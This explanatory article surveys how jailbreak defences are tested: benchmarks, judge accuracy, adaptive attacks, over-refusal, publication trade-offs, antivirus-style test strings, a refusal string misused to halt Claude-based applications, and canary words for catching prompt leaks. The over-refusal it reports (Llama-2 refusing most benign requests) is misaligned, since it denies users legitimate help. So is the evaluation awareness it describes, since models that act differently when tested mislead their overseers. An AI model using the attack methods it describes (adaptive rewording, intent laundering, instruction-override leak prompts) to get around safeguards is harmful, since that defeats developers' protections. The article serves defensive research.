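# Testing jailbreak defences without distributing harmful material: test strings, harmless substitutes and restricted attack corpora

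## What a jailbreak test contains and which parts are dangerous

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write about almost any subject, including ones its developer doesn't want it to help with. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and many add filters that screen inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output that these safeguards should prevent. People write jailbreaks by hand, for instance by presenting a request as role-play, and programs can search for them automatically. A jailbreak defence is anything a developer adds to stop jailbreaks, such as further training, extra instructions or another filter.

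Testing whether a defence works requires attacking it. The tester needs requests that the model should refuse and wordings that might get them past the defence, and each test run also produces the model's answers. Other researchers need the same material to repeat the test, but someone with bad intentions could use it too. How much it would help that person depends on which part they have.

### One test run

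*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) describes a public benchmark of 100 kinds of misuse, each with a one-sentence request, in ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies. The tester applies an attack, which rewrites the request or adds text to it, and sends the result to the system under test, which is the model and its defence. A judge, which can be a rule, a person or another model, then decides whether the response counts as a failure of the defence. The harness is the software that sends the inputs, records the responses and scores them.

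Chao and colleagues define the attacker's task as finding a prompt P for a harmful goal G such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True. Under this definition, the same response can count as a jailbreak with one judge but not with another.

A careful test also includes a run without any attack. Otherwise, a tester could credit the attack with answers that the model would have given anyway. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, scores each system on plain requests and again under attack, and calls the difference the resilience gap. A system that gives acceptable responses 80% of the time normally and 60% under attack has a gap of 20 points. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), the consortium's methodology paper, keeps this design.

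### From responses to a score

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that the judge counts as successful, and the defence success rate is one minus that share. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) defines the defence success rate as the probability that L(x), the system's response to a prompt x drawn from the attack, lies outside D\*, the set of unsafe outputs.

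Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests and sends each of them once in three different forms. The numbers are invented.

| What the tester sends | Responses judged harmful | Attack success rate | Defence success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, no attack | 5 | (baseline: 5%) | 95% |
| Requests with a known attack from a stored corpus | 20 | 20% | 80% |
| Requests with an attack built against this defence | 85 | 85% | 15% |

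Under the known attack the resilience gap is 15 points, and a developer who ran only that attack would think the defence fairly good.

The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. If an attacker tries ten variants of each of 100 requests and 60 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 6%. But if those 60 successes fall on 40 different requests, the rate per request is 40%. The difference matters because some attacks work by repetition. One attack tested in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, makes up to 10,000 tries per request. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a comparison of attacks and defences, therefore keeps the attacks' query budgets fixed when it adds the defences.

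Automated judges also make errors. Chao and colleagues compared six of them with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and responses. A rule that searches for set phrases matched the majority vote 56.0% of the time. The best judge, the open-weight model Llama-3-70B with a prompt written for the task, matched it 90.7% of the time.

Later evidence about automated judges is less reassuring. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examines 6,642 responses from attacked models, all flagged as harmful by one automated judge. By the paper's counts, human labellers agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22% (the text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). Four other judges from the literature did only slightly better than chance on average. Because the sample contains only flagged responses and pools several attacks, the 22% figure can't be used as an error rate for other tests. The result does show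 that an attack can have a high measured success rate because the judge mislabels harmless responses, even though the model's safeguards held.

The paper corrects the attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. In the invented example, if a person confirms 15 of the 20 flagged responses, precision is 75% and the corrected rate is 15%. This doesn't account for harmful responses the judge missed. If there were four among the other 80, the true rate is 19%, but finding them requires someone to read those responses too. MLCommons reports both kinds of error for version 0.5 of its benchmark. Its judge had a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%, which the consortium considers not yet good enough for high-stakes decisions. Checking a judge means reading the outputs, which may be the part of the test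 that a laboratory least wants to share.

### What each part would give a misuser

The request, the attack wording and the output of a finished test could each do harm. The repository of Chao and colleagues stores all three with the judge's verdict and the number of queries the attack needed, but they are easy to separate and carry different risks. The request and the output make up the payload, the harmful part of the test, and the attack wording is the vehicle. Maple and colleagues similarly distinguish hazards, the kinds of harm that can result, from attacks, the means of causing them.

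The request is usually the part of a jailbreak test least useful to someone who wants to misuse it. A typical one-sentence request states a goal but contains no method, and someone who wants to commit fraud doesn't need a benchmark to state that goal. Exceptions are likely in technical fields, where a precise question can reveal which step of a process is difficult. A long list of requests might also suggest ideas.

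Attack wording, by contrast, can be general. Some of the attacks that Maple and colleagues classify are fragments that an attacker can append to a wide variety of requests, and automated searches are designed to make them reusable. Someone who has such a fragment can use it to get answers on subjects that the original test didn't cover. But whether it works depends on the target model, and it can stop working. In 2024, Chao and colleagues reported that a popular hand-written template succeeded on 90% of requests to the open model Vicuna and on none to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They thought OpenAI had probably patched it. A company can patch a model on its own servers, but not copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

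A correct output is dangerous on its own, because anyone who has it can use it without a jailbreak or a model, even after the model is patched. But it is often unclear whether an output is correct. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated whether the model had complied, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. The paper also cites earlier studies in which a large fraction of supposed successes turned out to be invented or useless. An attack success rate is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the stored outputs are. Judging that requires an expert in the subject, and until one has checked the outputs, whoever holds them has to assume that some of them work.

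### Why the attack has to fit the defence

The jump from 20% to 85% in the invented example is smaller than those in published results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Some of these defences target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in an email or a web page divert the model from its user's task. Attack success rates rose from as low as 1% to above 95% for two defences that rely on rearranging or marking the prompt, and from 2% to 96% for one that relies on training.

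The difference was the attacker's knowledge and effort. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Nasr and colleagues' attacks run in a loop that produces candidate wordings, scores how the defended system reacts, keeps the most promising and builds the next batch from them. A language model, a genetic search or a person can produce the wordings, and people did it best. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the entrants in a contest with over 500 participants collectively succeeded every time. The rates are not comparable between defences because the team followed each defence's original test procedure. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that they had not merely fooled the scoring.

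Kim and colleagues point out that a defence has to hold against every attack, so its success rate against any single attack is only an upper bound on its strength. In their toy problem, a ban on one harmless word, the defence success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 8.7% when they rebuilt the attack against the defended model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against defences that had low attack success rates on fixed strings. The result comes from 40 cases chosen because the model was vulnerable to them.

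An attack corpus, a stored collection of jailbreak prompts, can show that a defence is weak but not that it is strong. To repeat an adaptive test in full, an outsider needs the program that generates the attacks, which is more useful to a misuser than any list of attacks it has produced. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their algorithm, but they published their methods because they judged defences that only appear to work to be the greater danger.

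### Harmless requests as a control

Jailbreak tests also include requests that the system ought to answer, because a system that refuses everything is useless even though its defence success rate is 100%. Failing to answer these requests is called over-refusal.

Chao and colleagues wrote a benign request on the same topic as each of their 100 harmful ones. On charity fraud, for example, the harmful request asks for help breaking the law, while the benign one asks about businesses that have broken it. Matching by topic exposes a defence that reacts to alarming keywords. Meta's 2023 model Llama-2 refused more than 60% of the benign requests even with no added defence, while Vicuna refused 9%. Three of the four attacks in the same study succeeded against Llama-2 between 0% and 3% of the time, and the fourth succeeded 90% of the time. Llama-2's resistance to the first three may partly reflect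 a general reluctance to answer.

Researchers still use this matched set, for instance in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), and now use others too. *TERM* (2026), which proposes a new defence, uses XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary or phrasing, and OKTest, which has 300 similar prompts. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, with role-play or a hypothetical framing around an innocent question. A model with 8 billion parameters refused these 17.5% of the time.

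Ordinary tests of usefulness miss refusals of harmless requests. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), models with either of two existing defences refused fewer than 1% of standard science, mathematics and coding tasks. On XSTest, the same defences raised the refusal rate by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points over the undefended model. The larger increase came from RPO, which adds an automatically optimised instruction to the prompt. RPO is also one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, with a success rate of 98%. The two studies used different models, so their figures can't be directly combined, but they suggest that a defence can refuse honest users and still fail to stop a determined attacker.

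Benign requests are the only part of the test that its owner can usually publish without worry. Chao and colleagues concede, though, that some of theirs are borderline and that companies might disagree about whether to answer them.

### Three things called a canary

Miners once took canaries underground to warn them of gas, and testers have borrowed the word for three different devices.

A test string is a harmless, agreed sequence of characters that a filter should react to. If the filter doesn't react when the tester sends the string, it is switched off or wrongly connected. A reaction shows only that the filter is running, not how well it recognises harmful text.

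A planted secret is a harmless value that the tester hides in a system's instructions or data. If it appears in the output, a protection has failed. Some defences instead treat a missing hidden value as the warning sign. Data Sentinel, for example, tells a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text, then flags the text if the key is missing from the model's output. Nasr and colleagues included Data Sentinel among the defences they examined, and their attack got past it in every case.

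A canary marker is a unique string that test creators put in their files so that developers can find the files and leave them out of training data. It is meant to prevent contamination, which is the presence of test material in a model's training data or within its reach during the test. A model that has already seen the questions may score well for that reason alone. The marker works only if developers look for it, and it does not prevent misuse, because anyone who has the file can still read it.

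### What makes a test authorised

A tester and a criminal can send the same prompt, and a company's monitoring software may not be able to tell them apart. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded commercial models partly because submitting harmful queries frequently led to account suspensions.

Authorised testing needs permission from the system's owner and a defined scope that states which systems may be tested, with which kinds of attack, and for how long. It also needs rules for handling the findings, such as who may store the outputs and who is told about a working attack before the public. Published studies often meet only part of this standard. Nasr and colleagues told the companies whose models they used about the purpose and scope of their contest, and Chao and colleagues sent their attacks and results to leading AI companies before releasing them, but notifying a company is not the same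 as getting its permission. Testers running an open-weight model on their own machine need little permission beyond the licence terms, but they must handle the outputs just as carefully.

Researchers disagree about what to do with the dangerous parts. One approach is to publish the real requests, attacks and outputs so that anyone can rerun the test, as Chao and colleagues did. Another is to replace the payload with something harmless that the system treats as forbidden, so that the test files contain nothing useful to an attacker. Kim and colleagues did this with a single word. Maple and colleagues would keep the material real but use access controls to limit it to qualified auditors and benchmark participants.

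## The case for publishing attack prompts and harmful requests

The main reason to publish attack prompts is that other people can then check the results. When Chao and colleagues released JailbreakBench in 2024, they complained that many earlier jailbreak studies were not reproducible because they withheld their prompts, kept their code closed, or tested commercial models that the company could change at any time. Someone who repeats a test on a commercial model a few months later may be testing a different system. Studies also calculated costs and success rates in ways that ruled out comparison. If such a study reports a low attack success rate against a defence, a reader can't tell whether the defence is strong or the tester ran the attacks badly.

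Later work on scoring supports the complaint. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open-weight models and scored the responses in three ways. Attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time on average when judged by keyword search, but 2.7% when a language model scored the same kind of attack against written instructions. A confused or irrelevant answer contains no refusal phrase, which may explain much of the gap. The team also sent each request 100 times with no attack. The keyword judge counted a success for every request, and the language model for half of them.

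Readers can't choose between such figures from the percentage alone, but they can score the responses again if they have them. Statistical checks on restricted results can't replace this rescoring, because readers still can't see the responses.

### How JailbreakBench works

Chao and colleagues wrote 55 of the 100 harmful requests, took 18 from an older set called AdvBench, and took 27 from an earlier competition and another set called HarmBench. They made sure each request was distinct and a model could fulfil it in text, since existing sets contained duplicates and impossible tasks. Each request comes with the opening of a compliant answer, which some automated attacks use as their target.

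The repository launched with prompts from four attacks. One was a popular hand-written template, and the other three used different kinds of automated search. Each entry also records the attack's settings.

The benchmark also fixes the threat model, meaning the assumptions about what the attacker can see and do. A submission must state whether the attacker can inspect the model's internals, can only send it inputs, or built the attack on a different model. Attackers may not change the system's standing instructions or write the beginning of the model's answer. All the models run without randomness and produce 150 tokens by default, roughly a hundred words. GPT-4 did almost as well as Llama-3-70B as a judge, but Chao and colleagues chose Llama because its weights are open and nobody else can change the version they use. Entrants may not use this judge while developing an attack or defence,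 because they could fool the judge instead of the model.

Chao and colleagues deliberately left the attacks unstandardised so that testers could adapt them to each defence. For their own first results, however, they only replayed prompts found on the undefended model, without adapting them. The strongest stored attack succeeded on 78% of requests to GPT-4 without a defence, and on 10% when a defence called Erase-and-Check screened the prompts.

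Chao and colleagues set a generous limit on over-refusal. They flag a new model or defence only if it refuses more than 90% of the matched benign requests, so even Llama-2 would pass. They describe the benign set as a quick check that can't replace full tests of usefulness.

Within two months of the preliminary release, other researchers, including Google's Gemini 1.5 team, had used its stored prompts, judge instructions or requests in their own papers.

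### AdvBench and HarmBench

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions. An attack succeeds on a string if the model outputs that exact text, and on an instruction if the model makes any attempt to comply. For instructions, the attacker looks for one wording that works on as many as possible. AdvBench was meant to supply requests that most models refused, and the paper explicitly set aside the question of what models should refuse.

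*HarmBench* (2024) was an attempt to make such tests comparable, and its first evaluation covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes HarmBench's requests as a mixture of plain requests, requests set in a realistic context, copyright violations and requests that include images. The review also reports that HarmBench's own judge agreed with people about as often as GPT-4 did. Because that judge was public, Chao and colleagues could compare the two on their own 300 examples. They got a different result, with the HarmBench judge agreeing with experts 78.3% of the time and GPT-4 90.3% of the time.

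Current models refuse most of the requests in both sets when a tester sends them unchanged. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and found average success rates of 3.86% on AdvBench and 10.55% on HarmBench. These low rates leave little room to measure an improvement, but they don't show that the models are safe. The requests are full of words that make bad intentions obvious, which someone planning real misuse would probably avoid. When Golchin and Wetter rewrote the requests without these words, the rates rose to 87.54% and 79.10%.

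They also found that more than 45% of the 520 instructions in the released version of AdvBench have a near-identical counterpart at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. A model that refuses one request in a cluster will probably refuse the rest, so the effective number of tests is much smaller than 520. Both authors work at Labelbox, a data company that could gain if developers came to distrust free datasets, but the files are public, so anyone can repeat the duplicate count.

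Researchers have since built harder sets, such as FORTRESS, which *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes as a collection of expert-written adversarial prompts on national security and public safety, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The older sets are still in use. *TERM*, for example, uses AdvBench and HarmBench to study how a model's internal layers separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

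### The argument from marginal risk

Publishing a prompt does harm only if it lets someone do something that would have been harder or impossible without it. This added harm is called the marginal risk, and people who favour openness think it is small.

They begin with the attack wording. Companies watch for popular jailbreaks and train or filter against them, so a published prompt may soon be useless. The hand-written template that failed on every request to GPT-4 is the standard example. Newer models also resist known methods better in general. *JailMeter* (2026) reports a rerun of 11 published methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families, in which success rates fell overall from older models to newer ones. (Some small models resisted only because they couldn't follow the attack's complicated instructions.)

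Even if a published prompt still works, a misuser could probably have produced one like it, because the code for most attacks was already public, as Chao and colleagues pointed out. The argument is stronger now that language models can write such code. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used one AI agent to read a paper on a jailbreak method, a second to write the program and a third to compare the program with the paper. The agents rebuilt 30 attacks in an average of 28.2 minutes each, eight of them without usable original code. The average success rate across all 30 was within 0.3 points of the published average, although individual attacks differed from their published rates by 5.7 points on average.

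On this view, the requests add even less. Most are generic, and Chao and colleagues argued that search engines already return most of the information a model would give in reply. Their repository also caps stored answers at 150 tokens, which is usually too short for a long procedure.

They weigh this small risk against the benefit to defenders, who can use the published prompts to train models to refuse them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats this hope but acknowledges that researchers have generally been hesitant to release such prompts. Open release also lets outsiders find faults in the tests, as happened with AdvBench's duplicates and HarmBench's judge.

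The argument is persuasive for old prompts and commonplace requests. But a prompt that is safe to publish because it no longer works on current models is, for the same reason, a poor test of them. Defenders would learn the most from prompts that still work.

### Fresh attacks and expert-written requests

How fast attacks expire is less clear than the template example suggests. Fang and colleagues ran their 30 rebuilt attacks, first described between late 2023 and late 2025, against ten models with the same AdvBench requests and the same judge. The average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 29.5% on GPT-5.1, a model from 2025. Six attacks never worked on GPT-5.1, but one worked 94% of the time. On the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the average was 9.13%, but the best attack reached 82%. Newer models are not necessarily more resistant, since the average was 71.4% on Qwen3-14B, another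 open-weight model from 2025.

These figures measure how long methods keep working. Individual prompts may well stop working sooner, because a stored prompt can't be reworded for each target the way a method's output can.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives the main reply to the marginal-risk argument. Anyone deciding on a release should ask whether the information merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. The answer depends on how severe the weakness is, whether it transfers to other models, whether an attacker can use it at scale, and whether anyone can patch it. All four factors weigh against publishing a new attack that works on almost any request and on many models, including open-weight ones. The benchmark's guidance therefore favours publishing overall results, broad attack categories and cleaned-up examples,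 but not working templates.

Automatic regeneration does not fully answer this. The agents that Fang and colleagues used needed a published paper to work from, and when the paper printed its templates, they copied them word for word. The results therefore show how little a second publication adds, but they do not measure the effect of publishing a new attack for the first time. Withholding code also made some difference, since giving the agents the authors' code as well as the paper raised the average success rate on five attacks from 66.5% to 86.3%. The team chose some of the five for their unusually large gains, so the typical difference may be smaller.

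Both sides can cite that result. Without the code, a misuser gets a weaker attack, though it still works on most requests. A defender without the code also has to test with a weaker attack, and so will overestimate the defence. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their own system could make misuse easier, and they released its code.

Requests written by experts pose a separate difficulty because a precise technical question can itself be informative, and a search engine can't replace it for someone who wouldn't have known what to search for. The claim that requests are generic was about JailbreakBench's 100 one-sentence goals and doesn't extend to these questions. Some expert-written material is already in circulation. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025), a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, reused 180 pairs of prompts from FORTRESS, each with an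 adversarial and a benign version. Withholding those prompts now would achieve little, but their circulation doesn't justify releasing new ones.

Several recent papers publish only part of their material. *ADVERSA* (2026), which tested commercial models in multi-turn conversations, names the general framings that worked. It withholds the exact prompts on the grounds that they would help misusers more than research, but researchers can request them from the author. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes a defence, favours releasing evaluation scripts and lightly redacted outputs over material that others could directly reuse. This lets readers check part of the scoring but not rerun every attack.

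Measuring how often people with bad intentions use published prompts, and with what success, would settle the dispute. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) traces how jailbreaks from a public website become popular and fade, but it simulates the users. In its model, novices pick prompts in proportion to the votes each has on the site, and experienced users follow whichever prompts are gaining votes fastest. The resulting curves are useful for testing a detector against changing attacks, but they aren't a record of misuse. Neither this work nor the reruns of old methods can show how much harm a given release caused or prevented.

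### How public sets age

A public set becomes less useful as a test even if nobody misuses it, partly because contamination is hard to avoid once the prompts are on the web.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for this effect in ten guard models, which are separate filters that label prompts as safe or unsafe. The test used 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best filter overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. One of IBM's filters had the smallest drop, 6.5 percentage points, but it sometimes answered a harmful request instead of labelling it.

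Training on the public prompts would explain the large drop, but so would a difference in difficulty. Many of the new prompts present the request as business or research, while 500 of the public ones are jailbreaks that people shared in 2022 and 2023. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester would need new prompts in the same styles as the public ones.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger gap for an existing detector. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on JailbreakBench's 200 requests. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because JailbreakBench's requests contain no attack wording. A detector designed to look for such wording could miss all of them without having memorised anything.

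A model may also recognise that it is being tested without having seen the particular questions, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined 37 open-weight models and found that 24 could tell tests from ordinary use better than chance. The best scored 0.714, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team also changed the framing of HarmBench requests. This had a statistically significant effect in 21 of 140 comparisons, and in the largest case compliance rose by 30 percentage points. It is hard to know how much of this is due to awareness, since hypothetical framing is itself a familiar jailbreak.

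Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises both sides. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that open-weight reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not their written reasoning mentioned a test. Aranguri and Bloom found that mentioning a test was correlated with safer behaviour across models, and that it caused more refusals in one model, Kimi K2.5, on FORTRESS. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that researchers have changed models' compliance with harmful requests by manipulating their internal representation of being tested, so the written reasoning may reveal only part of the effect. Any effect may also be growing. A LessWrong post, *tracing eval awareness emergence through training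 of olmo 3*, cites work by the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute in which newer open-weight models mentioned being tested more often.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of publication. To isolate it, researchers would have to compare a model's refusals on published requests with its refusals on unpublished ones of the same kind, ideally before and after publication. Even keeping the requests secret might not be enough. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also describes an experiment in which training on documents about how evaluations work made models score better on safety benchmarks, although the models never mentioned a test.

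One way to keep a benchmark from going out of date is to keep replacing its prompts. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) proposes turning the output of attack algorithms into a benchmark that its maintainers can renew, so that everyone tests on the same prompts but no set has to last for years. But a renewed public set consists of attacks that still work, and publishing those carries the highest marginal risk.

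## Test strings and planted secrets

Antivirus companies faced a similar problem long before chatbots existed. Their customers wanted to see the protection work, and the obvious test was to give it a virus. *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, a web page from the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research (EICAR), compares this to setting fire to an office dustbin to test the smoke detector. The page instead offers a test string that antivirus companies have agreed to detect.

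AI developers have borrowed the idea of test strings, and some also plant secrets in a model's instructions. Neither method needs harmful material, so anyone can publish the tests, but both check less than their names suggest.

### The antivirus test file

Antivirus researchers created the EICAR test file in the early 1990s. Its 68 characters are all capital letters, digits or punctuation marks, so that a helpdesk worker could read them out over the telephone and a customer could type them into a text editor. The file is also a working program for DOS, an early operating system for personal computers. If the antivirus software lets it run, the program only prints a message identifying itself.

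Before this, most antivirus companies had their own test files, which other companies' products did not detect. A single file let customers run the same check on any product. It also gave researchers something to send people who asked them for viruses. Researchers could send encrypted samples of real viruses to trusted colleagues and refuse strangers, but EICAR notes that many requests came from ordinary customers. They wanted to check an installation, rehearse their company's response to a virus or show colleagues what an alert looks like, none of which required a real virus.

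A scanner that reacts to the file is running and supports the test. The reaction proves little else, because the scanner only has to match one known sequence, whereas it finds much real malware by analysing what a program does. *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), therefore rejects the file as a way of comparing products and suggests that "installation check file" would be a better name. A scanner that doesn't react isn't necessarily poor, since support for the file is voluntary.

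EICAR tells users that their scanner will treat the test file like any infected file, but AMTSO reports that scanners rarely react to it exactly as they would to a real infection, partly because most security researchers think it wrong to label a harmless file as malicious. A company that rehearses its procedures with the file may therefore see a different message from the one a real virus would produce.

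EICAR also supplies its test file inside a zip archive, and inside an archive within an archive, to show how many layers a scanner checks. AMTSO describes another test file, CloudCar, that only a company's online service recognises. The scanner should miss it when the network is disconnected and detect it when connected, so the tester knows that the online service detected it.

Changing the string is less useful. Testers have altered or encrypted it to study how scanners work, but the result is neither the agreed test file nor malware, so failing to detect it is not an error. Abrams (1999), in *Giving the EICAR test file some teeth*, had already warned that people who used the file for new purposes might wrongly believe they were learning something. Abrams knew of one scanner that reacted to the first 30 characters alone.

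The original definition also required companies to detect any file that began with the string, with no limit on what could follow. A worm called Bat/Bwg.a@MM began with the string, and many products at first reported it as the harmless test file. Some products wrongly reacted to documents that merely contained the string somewhere. In 2003, EICAR and the antivirus companies agreed on a stricter definition. The file must begin with the 68-character string and may not exceed 128 characters in total, and only spaces, tabs, line breaks and an end-of-file character may follow the string.

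Spam filters have an equivalent called GTUBE, the Generic Test for Unsolicited Bulk Email. In *The GTUBE*, Apache SpamAssassin asks developers to make their filters react to another 68-character string in the message body, so users can check that the filter is scanning incoming mail.

### Passing test strings through a model

An application built on a language model may send the model's output through a virus scanner or a spam filter before anyone receives it. The open-source program garak, which tests language models for weaknesses, can check whether such a filter is in place. It has probes for the EICAR file, GTUBE and a similar string that tests phishing filters. Each probe prompts the model to write one of these strings, and a matching detector searches the response for it.

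This test fails if nothing removes the EICAR string before it reaches the tester. There may be no scanner, or the scanner may not support the test file. A scanner that follows the 2003 definition might also ignore the string because the model put an introductory sentence in front of it.

If a response doesn't contain the string, a filter may have removed it, but the model may also have refused to write it or got one of the 68 characters wrong. To tell these cases apart, the tester would have to see the model's output before it reaches the filter. garak's detector counts any response without the string as a pass.

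garak's developers describe the phishing probe as a check on the model's safeguards against writing phishing emails. The probe can't show that, because the string deceives nobody and a model has no reason to refuse to copy it. They are more careful about the EICAR probe, which they recommend only for systems that ought to scan for viruses. All three probes are off by default.

### Anthropic's refusal string

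The closest AI counterpart to the EICAR file was a string that Anthropic published for developers who build on its Claude models. Since Claude 4, Anthropic has run classifiers, which sort text into acceptable and unacceptable, while Claude is writing its response. If a classifier intervenes, the response stops and the application receives a refusal code.

In the original design, the code came without an explanation, so the application had to write its own message to the user, who might already have seen half a sentence of the response. The application also had to remove or change the refused part of the conversation, because otherwise every later request would also be refused.

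Without a test string, developers who wanted to check how their applications handled a refusal would have had to send Claude a request that broke Anthropic's rules and risk losing their accounts. In September 2025, Anthropic's documentation included a fixed string they could send instead. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that the string reliably produced a refusal, so developers could repeat the test. Anthropic also documented a second string, for testing how an application handles hidden parts of Claude's reasoning, but it often failed in Frichette's limited tests.

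The refusal string tested whether the application detected the refusal code, gave the user a sensible message and cleared the conversation. It did not test the classifier's accuracy, because a classifier that missed every dangerous request or blocked half of the harmless ones would still have passed. Software can match a fixed string without a classifier, so the refusal didn't even prove that the classifier was running.

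The test also covered only one of three ways Claude's systems can turn down a request. Claude may decline in its own words, in which case the application receives an ordinary reply with no refusal code. The system can also reject an invalid input with an error code before Claude responds. An application that handles the test string correctly could still mishandle the other two.

Anthropic told developers to send the string as their prompt, but it worked anywhere in the text Claude received. Applications often give Claude text written by strangers, such as web pages, support tickets or other users' messages. According to Frichette, anyone who could put the string into such text could force a refusal. If the application kept the text in the conversation history, every later request failed until someone removed it.

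An attacker could use this to halt an automated process such as code review, or to stop a compliance tool from examining the attacker's messages. The refusal also revealed that the application ran on Claude. Frichette considers this a weakness in applications that accept untrusted text rather than in Claude, and advises developers to filter out the string and watch for sudden increases in refusals.

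People did use the string this way. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a blog post written in the voice of an AI agent, describes sessions that ended whenever the agent's software fetched its Wikipedia talk page, where someone had posted the string. This is a single account from an unusual source, but commenters on Aphyr's *Blocking Claude* also discuss putting the string on websites to keep Claude out. One had tried it, apparently without success. When another commenter objected to publishing the string, Aphyr suggested asking Anthropic to remove it from the documentation.

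The 2003 change to the EICAR definition addressed a similar weakness by letting antivirus scanners ignore the test string in the middle of a document. Anthropic could likewise have made Claude react only when the string was a user's entire message. That would have been enough for most developers' tests, and text from a web page would rarely have triggered the reaction.

Anthropic has since withdrawn the string. By mid-May 2026, it no longer appeared in Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*, an updated version of the page that had contained it. Frichette reports that as of May the string no longer triggers a refusal. The exact date of the change is unclear, because the string does not appear in the entries from 19 November 2025 to 2 June 2026 in the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform*. Those notes do list two changes to refusals around that time, one to the information that accompanies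 them and one to billing.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a later version of the page with sample code for Claude Opus 5.5, has no test string either. Refusals now come with a category and a short explanation, and Anthropic advises developers to retry refused requests on another Claude model. It also warns that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so software that only counts errors will miss it. Developers can test how their application handles refusals by passing it a made-up one in the documented format. This checks much of the same code without sending anything to Claude or creating a trigger that strangers could misuse.

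### Secrets in the system instructions

Developers usually give a model standing instructions that users can't see, and an attack that gets the model to reveal them is called a prompt leak. To catch leaks, an application can generate a random value, add it to the instructions and search every response for it. The value is very unlikely to appear otherwise, so a match is strong evidence of a leak, and no judge has to decide whether the response is harmful.

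Vigil and Rebuff, two open-source tools for detecting prompt injection, include such a check, which their developers call a canary word (unrelated to the canary markers in benchmark files). By default, each tool puts a new random value, enclosed in special characters, at the beginning of the instructions. The value is 16 characters long in Vigil and 8 in Rebuff.

Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested both checks on an application that answers questions about stored documents, using OpenAI's older model GPT-3.5-turbo. They wrote prompts that asked for the application's instructions, either directly or with tricks such as deliberate misspellings or a demand to ignore earlier instructions. They sorted the prompts into 11 classes by the tricks used. From each class they kept 1,000 prompts that had leaked the instructions, so a check that worked as intended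 should have caught nearly all of them.

| Tool | Where the secret was | Leak prompts detected, by class |
|---|---|---|
| Vigil | Before the instructions (default) | 0% |
| Vigil | Between two sentences of the instructions | 0% |
| Rebuff | Before the instructions (default) | 0–1% |
| Rebuff | Between two sentences of the instructions | A few prompts |
| Rebuff | In an added line explaining the secret | 41–94% |

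The model repeated its instructions but left out the secret. Gakh and Bahsi suggest that it didn't treat a random value at the top as part of the instructions. Moving the value into the middle of the text barely helped. From manual tests, they concluded that the model mistook Vigil's special characters for code comment markers and so ignored the text between them. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them separately.

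Telling the model about the secret improved detection. Gakh and Bahsi added a line to the end of the instructions that gave the secret value and told the model to include it only if someone asked for the instructions. Rebuff then detected 41% of the plain requests and 94% of the prompts in the class with the highest detection rate, which combined two tricks. The average over all 11 classes was 72%.

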